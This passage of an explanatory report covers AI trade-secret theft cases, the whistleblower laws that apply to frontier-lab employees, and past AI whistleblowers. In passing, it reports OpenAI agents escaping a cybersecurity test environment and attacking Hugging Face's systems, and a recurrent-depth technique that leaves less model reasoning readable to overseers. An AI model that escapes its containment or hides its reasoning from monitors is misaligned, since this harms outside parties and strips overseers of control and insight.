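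Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google. In his August ruling he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding spent a year copying files but achieved little with them.

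Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*). Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they don't show that the five entities received Google's secrets.

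### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

US prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

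The recorder was a microcontroller that sold for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say that someone used an AI chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's wife to ask how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television.

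OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. But in a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. They said many of these dealt with "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also described AI-generated transcripts, uploads to Dropbox, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of audio in total, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

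In October OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he obtained the contents of conversations. Meetings in that room often covered research, technical progress, product plans and dealings with governments. A rival laboratory that heard them might learn which projects OpenAI was devoting its chips to and which had produced disappointing results, and could choose its own experiments accordingly. It would probably not learn the settings of a training run, because executives rarely discuss those.

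Someone negotiating with OpenAI could use such recordings more directly. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. A government that knew what OpenAI hoped to get from a deal could bargain harder, even if it never trained a model. Amy Kremer of the advocacy group Humans First told Fox News Digital, as quoted by Mint, that a spy can gain from knowing a company's research and partners without stealing "an entire AI model".

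Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government while he made the recordings. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the government, and the defence has described him as an overly curious tinkerer. Prosecutors have not publicly shown that anyone else received a recording. A jury could convict him on the present charge for bugging the room without deciding whether he took trade secrets or for whom.

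Chhabria, who is also hearing this case, asked in November whether Alfozan should remain in jail unless the government produced evidence for a more serious charge. A court later released him on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported on 3 December that prosecutors wanted him back in custody.

### Who gains from a leak and who gains from a theft

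Competitors, governments and the public can all read a press leak. A thief usually has one recipient in mind, and that recipient has good reason to keep quiet, because publishing the secret would give it to other competitors and reveal the theft.

Suppose developer A has four units of computing power and a secret method that doubles what each unit achieves. B and C have three units each, D has two, and none of them knows the method. The table gives each developer's effective computing power if the method stays secret, if it becomes public, and if only D steals it. (It assumes that everyone who learns the method can use it at once, which is generous.)

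| What happens to the method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays secret | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| It becomes public | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Only D obtains it | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

After a public leak, A's advantage over its nearest rival falls from about 2.7 times to 1.3 times. After a theft, it falls only to 2 times, and D, which has the least hardware, moves from last place to second. B and C are no better off, and they don't know that D has passed them. A theft can therefore give a second developer the method while it stays secret from everyone else. Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project similarly passed its secrets to a single government.

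When a method appears in the press, the company that developed it knows it has lost the secret and can plan for that, but it may not notice a theft. Google didn't know for more than a year and a half that Ding had its documents. A company that never discovers a theft may go on believing in a lead it no longer has, and governments that rely on its account of that lead would be misled too.

Insiders may steal secrets for themselves rather than for a state, although people often assume the recipient is a state. In the one case here that has reached a verdict, the man convicted seems to have wanted the secrets mainly for his own start-up, and the judge found the evidence of any link to a government's interests too weak. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that hostile governments now target the largest technology companies,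 and laboratories have begun hiring former intelligence officers in response. In another case, a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers for allegedly stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places that included Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, but these are only charges.

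Court records are a poor guide to how often theft succeeds, though, because they cover only people who were caught. Ding drew attention by uploading more files from China and pitching his company at a public investor conference, and a routine check found the recorder at OpenAI. A more careful insider, working for a buyer with its own chips and engineers, might never be indicted, and the first sign of the theft might be a rival's unexpectedly good model. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the improvement came from theft, a clever hire, distillation or the rival's own research.

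## What whistleblower law lets an AI employee reveal

An employee who tells a reporter about a secret model can lose their job and face a lawsuit, even if they only wanted to warn people. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who warn officials instead. But each law covers only certain workers, subjects and recipients, and a report outside those limits may have no protection. (Reports about classified work follow separate rules.)

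### The immunity in federal trade secret law

The DTSA gives whistleblowers immunity only for certain disclosures. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal, which the public can't read. Contractors have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the DTSA.

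The law professor Peter Menell calls this arrangement a "cone of silence" in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Officials and lawyers already have duties to protect confidential information, so a report can help enforce the law without giving the secret to a competitor.

Courts haven't always applied the immunity as generously as Menell would like. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the first reported decision on it, an insurance company sued a director who had carried boxes of documents out of its offices and given documents to his lawyer. He said they might be evidence in government inquiries. The judge refused to dismiss the case because nobody had yet established what he had taken or whether he planned to use it for anything else, and ordered him to hand the documents to the court, destroy any copies and give nothing to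 third parties without permission. Menell argues that this defeated the immunity's purpose of sparing whistleblowers the cost of defending a lawsuit. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2018) describes a case in which a court granted the immunity to a dismissed manager, whose former employer had accused her of improperly disclosing secrets to her lawyer.

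The immunity covers only claims under trade secret law. An employer can still dismiss the whistleblower or sue for breach of contract, unless another law prevents it. The immunity also doesn't excuse unauthorised access, so an engineer who breaks into a restricted folder to collect evidence may still be liable.

The most important limit for secret AI advantages is that the whistleblower must suspect a violation of law. American law doesn't generally require a company to release its best model or to announce that it has one. A developer could keep a model to itself for two years and use it to build the next one without breaking any law. An engineer who described that model to the Justice Department would have no violation to report, so the immunity wouldn't cover any trade secrets in the description.

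### Who can report a danger under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects some reports of danger even if the company has broken no law. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is about four and a half times the computation implied by SemiAnalysis's figures for GPT-4. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

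LawAI's January 2026 legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Others have probably crossed the law's computing threshold since, but companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so their employees may know better than outsiders whether the law applies.

The protection for reports of danger applies only to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful theft of model weights and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. LawAI notes that a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. Until a court settles the definition, an engineer who trains models can't be sure of being protected.

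Contractors are not covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, so the exclusion may leave out some of the first people to see what an unreleased model can do.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

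- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A company that used a secret model to dominate its industry or influence a government would meet none of these conditions. Under the law, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. LawAI notes that the law also excludes crimes that a person directs a model to commit, unless the model escapes control or helps with one of the listed weapons.

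The employee may take the report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect someone who tells the public, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report on its investigation every month. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least every three months, except with any officer or director a report accuses. Anonymity may offer little protection if only a dozen people know that a model exists, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report.

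An employee who sues over retaliation, such as a dismissal, must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The employee can recover damages and legal fees, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. LawAI doubts that this fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules, such as the ban on misleading statements.

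### SB 53's reports on models used inside the company

SB 53 also imposes duties that cover unreleased models, and employees can report violations of them. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use.

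California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a manager, whether or not SB 53 covers them. A training engineer who discovers that the company left a risk assessment out of its summaries could therefore report the omission.

The public won't see the summaries, because the final law exempts them from public records requests. Legislators also removed a requirement to publish the underlying assessments, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Developers must publish a report on a new model when they deploy it, but SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to someone outside the company, so they don't have to publish one for a model used only internally.

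The summaries also cover danger, so they needn't reveal that a company is ahead. A company could truthfully tell the state that an internal model posed little catastrophic risk without mentioning that the model was a year ahead of anything on sale.

### New York and the proposed federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but contains no employee protections. Employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's general law. It covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. LawAI says a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Whistleblowers can tell a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public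 body. Once the RAISE Act is in force, employees will also be able to report breaches of it under section 740. A researcher who lives and works in San Francisco probably can't use the New York law.

A federal bill would give AI workers across the country something similar. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or a person inside the company with authority to act.

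The bill also protects people who report security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. An engineer could use this provision to warn that a laboratory was guarding its model weights badly. If somebody then fixed the problem, the report would help the laboratory keep its lead.

Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back and double the lost pay. Employers couldn't use contracts to remove these rights, which would help people asked to sign restrictive exit agreements like those OpenAI once used.

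But the bill would protect only "lawful" acts, and it doesn't amend the DTSA's immunity. Ignoring a danger isn't always illegal, so the immunity might not cover an engineer who reveals a secret training method when reporting one. The company could then argue that the disclosure was unlawful, so the new law didn't protect it either. Reporting a danger under SB 53 could raise the same problem with federal trade secret law. An engineer would be safer describing what the model can do and leaving out how the company built it.

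S. 1792 has not become law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it was still pending on 5 November, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which one senator can block. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

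A separate package in the House of Representatives would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a floor vote in December. Whether SB 53's employee protections survived would depend on the final wording.

### The European directive and the AI Act

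Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects a wide group, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and whistleblowers' relatives who might face retaliation in their own work. LawAI regards SB 53's lack of protection for relatives as a weakness, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

A worker covered by the directive can report to the employer or go straight to a public authority. The worker may also tell the public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the worker has good reason to believe the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The disclosure can include a trade secret if the worker reasonably believes revealing it is necessary to expose the breach. None of the American laws described here gives an AI worker a comparable right to reveal a trade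 secret to the public.

But the directive, like the DTSA's immunity, depends on a breach of law, and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. The Act's preamble suggests that a model may fall outside the rules if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts much research and development before release. A company that used a secret model only to help design its successor might therefore not break any law.

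The directive works through the national laws of EU members, so it is most useful to staff in offices in cities such as Dublin or Paris. Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law, which protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

### What securities law adds at a listed company

Securities law can help an employee reveal that a company has misled investors about an AI model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager.

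The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people whose original information leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million in penalties. They can receive between 10% and 30% of the money. The rewards also cover information about private companies, because those companies sell shares too. An SEC rule also forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's own protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

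Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore adds Sarbanes-Oxley protection for its staff, including those who raise a concern only with a manager. As a listed company, Anthropic also regularly makes statements to investors about its products, risks and finances, and an engineer may know that one of them is false.

In the SEC's AI cases mentioned by Legal 500, two investment advisers settled charges that they had overstated their use of AI, a practice called AI washing. A company with a secret model would be understating what it had, which is harder to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence violates the main provision against misleading investors only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company that told investors its best model was already on sale, while running a much stronger one internally, could violate that provision, but a company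 that never discussed the subject might not. The rules for stock market listing documents are stricter, because the company must include certain facts whether or not it has mentioned the subject elsewhere.

### An engineer who learns about a secret model

Suppose Lena trains models at a large frontier developer in San Francisco but isn't on the safety team. She learns that an unreleased model can finish in a day research projects that the company's public model can't do at all, and that the company uses it only to develop its next model. She also knows the training method that produced the improvement.

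If this is all Lena knows, none of these laws clearly protects her for telling an official, because she has neither a violation nor a danger to report. She can raise the matter with her manager. The table shows what else she might need to know for each law to protect her.

| Law | What else Lena would need to know or suspect | Whom she could tell |
|---|---|---|
| DTSA immunity | The company has broken some law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence |
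| SB 53, reports of danger | The model poses a catastrophic risk, and handling such risks is part of her job | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone responsible inside the company |
| California's general law | The company withheld a risk assessment from the state or ignored its own safety framework | A government agency or a manager |
| New York's general law, if she worked there | The model is a danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
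| EU directive, if she worked there | The company has breached the AI Act | The company, an authority and sometimes the public |
| Securities law | The company has misled investors about the model | The SEC, and at a listed company also Congress or a manager |
| S. 1792, if it passes | The company has failed to deal with a serious danger | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone responsible inside the company |

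Lena's training method is unlikely to reach a rival by any of these routes. To show that the company hid a risk assessment, for example, she needs the assessment and the date of the summary that omitted it. Revealing the method would not strengthen her report and would expose her to more legal risk. California exempts covered employees' SB 53 reports from public records requests, and officials must consider the risk to trade secrets before passing those reports to other agencies. Federal officials can face prosecution for revealing trade secrets without authority.

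The method could still get out in unusual ways. A member of Congress could read it aloud at a hearing, since the Constitution protects what members say there. A foreign state could steal it from an agency's computers, or the government could pass the method to a developer it preferred. If Lena worked in the EU, she might be able to publish the method herself, but only if she reasonably thought the public needed it to understand the breach.

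An investigation or hearing would be more likely to reveal that the model exists. Rivals might then move researchers and chips onto similar work, as they could have done after the reports about Q*.

Lena could help a rival much more by going to work for it, even if she never used the secret method. California law would let her start the next day, and her right to do that is clearer than her right to tell the Attorney General that the model exists.

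### The argument over broader protection

Supporters of broader protection argue that workers shouldn't have to identify a law their company has broken before warning the government about a serious danger. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that escaped a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. It's unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told an official. The 22 organisations whose letter appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* similarly argue that insiders have often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

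For decades, federal law has used the same standard as S. 1792 to protect government employees who report substantial and specific dangers. Sayidali and colleagues say courts haven't required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The standard is also easier to apply than SB 53's threshold. An engineer may have good reason to think a model could help someone make a weapon, but be unable to estimate whether the weapon would harm 40 people or 60.

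Supporters also see whistleblowing as a way to check what companies tell the public and the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, names whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and published information as main sources of transparency. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argues for using whistleblower protection to counterbalance trade secrecy. She writes about discrimination by algorithms, where companies' secrecy can keep people from finding out why a system treated them as it did. The same reasoning applies to a model that outsiders don't know exists.

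Even S. 1792 would not protect a report that revealed only a large lead. A simpler remedy might be to require companies to tell the government about any internal model that is far more capable than their public ones. An employee could then use existing whistleblower laws to report a company that failed to do so, and the report would need to contain only the model's test results.

Companies worry about what employees take when they collect evidence. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, describes companies discovering that former workers had sent themselves many confidential messages before bringing a whistleblower claim, and says employers often have limited options. At an AI laboratory, a single message might contain a valuable training method. A dishonest employee could also copy files for a rival and later claim they were planning to report wrongdoing.

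Existing law gives companies some defence against this. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) advises them to examine how the employee disclosed the secret, because the DTSA's immunity doesn't cover a disclosure to a journalist or a competitor. Menell, who wants courts to apply the immunity more readily, would still let an employer sue if it had concrete evidence that the employee had shared a secret outside the protected routes. Lawmakers could also protect reports about more kinds of danger without letting employees send them to more people. Officials could inspect sensitive documents at the company, so employees wouldn't need to copy them.

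This compromise works only if the officials can act on the report. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 would not clearly protect a covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk, saw nothing happen, and then told the public.

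## What AI whistleblowers have disclosed, and what followed

Since 2024, most AI insiders who have spoken up have gone to the press or the public, where American law protects them least. News reports call nearly all of them whistleblowers, which is accurate in the everyday sense because they warned of danger from inside a company. Among the best-known cases, though, only a 2024 complaint to the SEC clearly counts as whistleblowing in the legal sense. Most of the warnings have been general, because people without legal protection have good reason to leave out confidential details.

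### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused to sign and said he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to do so. Within about a week of the first report, and without an order from any court or regulator, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

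On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that protecting only reports of illegal conduct was inadequate, as supporters of S. 1792 later did. They asked companies to set up an anonymous channel for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. But they accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets.

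In July the Washington Post reported on the complaint to the SEC. The whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to SEC rewards and ask the company's permission before telling federal regulators anything. They also sent the complaint to Senator Grassley, who introduced his AI whistleblower bill the following year. What the SEC did with the complaint isn't public.

A rival would have learned about OpenAI's contracts from these disclosures but almost nothing about its models. Kokotajlo did tell the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing the then unreleased GPT-4 on users in India, without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it, by which time GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year.

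### The public warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of political advocacy that disclosed no secrets. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier laboratory staff, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

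Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after four months there. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He probably knew a lot that would have been useful to competitors, but press accounts of his posts and interviews mention no training method. A rival could have learned much more from his earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic than from his resignation.

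Coxon also reported no wrongdoing at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. His claim was about where the industry was heading, so he could make it without revealing any documents, and whistleblower law had little to do with it.

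Within days, Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development should slow down. But Coxon's warning came amid other pressure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, had published its report on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face less than two weeks earlier, and Coxon said it had shaken him.

On 5 October former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified to the New York City Council. Coxon repeated his warning, and Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slowdown, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports. Council Speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to send representatives only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI didn't attend. The representatives answered questions under oath, but none gave a figure when Menin asked them to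 quantify the worst-case risk. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Reports of the hearing don't mention any hidden model or method.

### Warnings about weak security

Some insiders have warned that their company's secrets were too easy to steal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who say staff had been raising such concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report that two employees emailed top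 executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. The Indian Express reported that it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security systems. If warnings about weak security lead a company to improve it, they make a secret advantage easier to keep.

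### Whether any whistleblower has revealed a technique

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came closest to revealing a hidden capability. In June 2022 he published a long conversation with LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot that he believed was sentient, and Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. More than five months before ChatGPT came out, readers could see how fluently the model conversed. But competitors already knew LaMDA existed, because Google had demonstrated it in 2021 and described it in a paper, and the transcript didn't show how to train a chatbot.

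The dispute that came closest to exposing a method began on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but left less of its reasoning for people to inspect. Mint's *Caution* identifies the technique as recurrent depth. Reasoning models usually write out their steps, which researchers can read. A model that uses recurrent depth passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before writing the next word, so some of its reasoning never appears as text.

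OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, says investigators asked three safety researchers (Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni) to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some of them had sent him disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

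OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, said their public letter had left out a significant breach of trust. The researchers deny sharing confidential information. They also deny being the source for The Information, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and Greenblatt denies passing secrets to reporters. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to avoid less readable designs, and that he removed company secrets first. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it fired them for a leak, for safety advocacy or for both.

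Competitors probably learned little from the leak about how to build Astra. Academic researchers had already published a language model with recurrent depth in February 2025, and РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, a Ukrainian account of The Information's article, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar approaches. The news that OpenAI had made the technique work in its best model could still have encouraged them to give it more computing time. The leak to the press was anonymous, and nobody has shown that it came from a whistleblower.

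No AI whistleblower is publicly known to have taught a rival a technique or revealed a capability that rivals had never heard of. Officials may have received such information in confidential reports, which rivals wouldn't normally see.

Whistleblowers have had more effect on how much outsiders can inspect. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic later agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including internal tools and office space, but told employees not to share categories such as model architectures, which it considered likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Evaluators with such access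 might discover that a company has a much stronger internal model, but they could tell a rival little about how to build it.

### Why AI staff keep quiet

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had, and that outside investigators found at least one other incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But a secret model that never leaves its developer's systems has no outside victims to expose it, so the public would depend on staff to learn about it.

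AI whistleblowers can lose a lot of money by speaking up. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. Other researchers who quit over safety had usually waited until their shares vested, according to the Free Press Journal. Whistleblowers can also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and accused him of leaking. He says the real reason was his memo to the board about weak security, which OpenAI denied. All four people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter while working at OpenAI did so anonymously.

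Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is in a dispute with the company, and his account doesn't show how many people feel this way. Coxon describes milder self-censorship in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He says executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

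Employees may also tell evaluators less than they know. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists self-censorship among the practical obstacles to outside reviews of whether a company follows its own safety rules. But it also cites research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators could therefore help, and the three fired researchers asked OpenAI to write some.

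Many AI employees speak publicly about the dangers of AI in general terms. Evan Hubinger, for example, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Staff have the most reason to keep quiet about specific facts, such as what an unreleased model can do.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for lessons in older cases from other industries. They sampled cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

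Where the evidence was unclear, the count is a range. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds all the unclear ones.

| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral reasons were at least part of the motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge was part of the motive | At least 33% |
| Money was part of the motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation weighed against reporting | 43–83% |
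| Doubt that anyone would act weighed against reporting | 40–83% |
| Fear of losing social standing weighed against reporting | 47–77% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The employer unjustly dismissed the whistleblower | 20–30% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower's career benefited | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders heard employees' security warnings before those warnings reached the press.

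The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became well known. Fear of retaliation didn't stop any of them, so the sample doesn't measure how many others it did stop. Journalists may also be more interested in a whistleblower who lost their job than in one whose manager fixed the problem, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. The sample is also small. Even if Beri and Baker had drawn it from all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would fit a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

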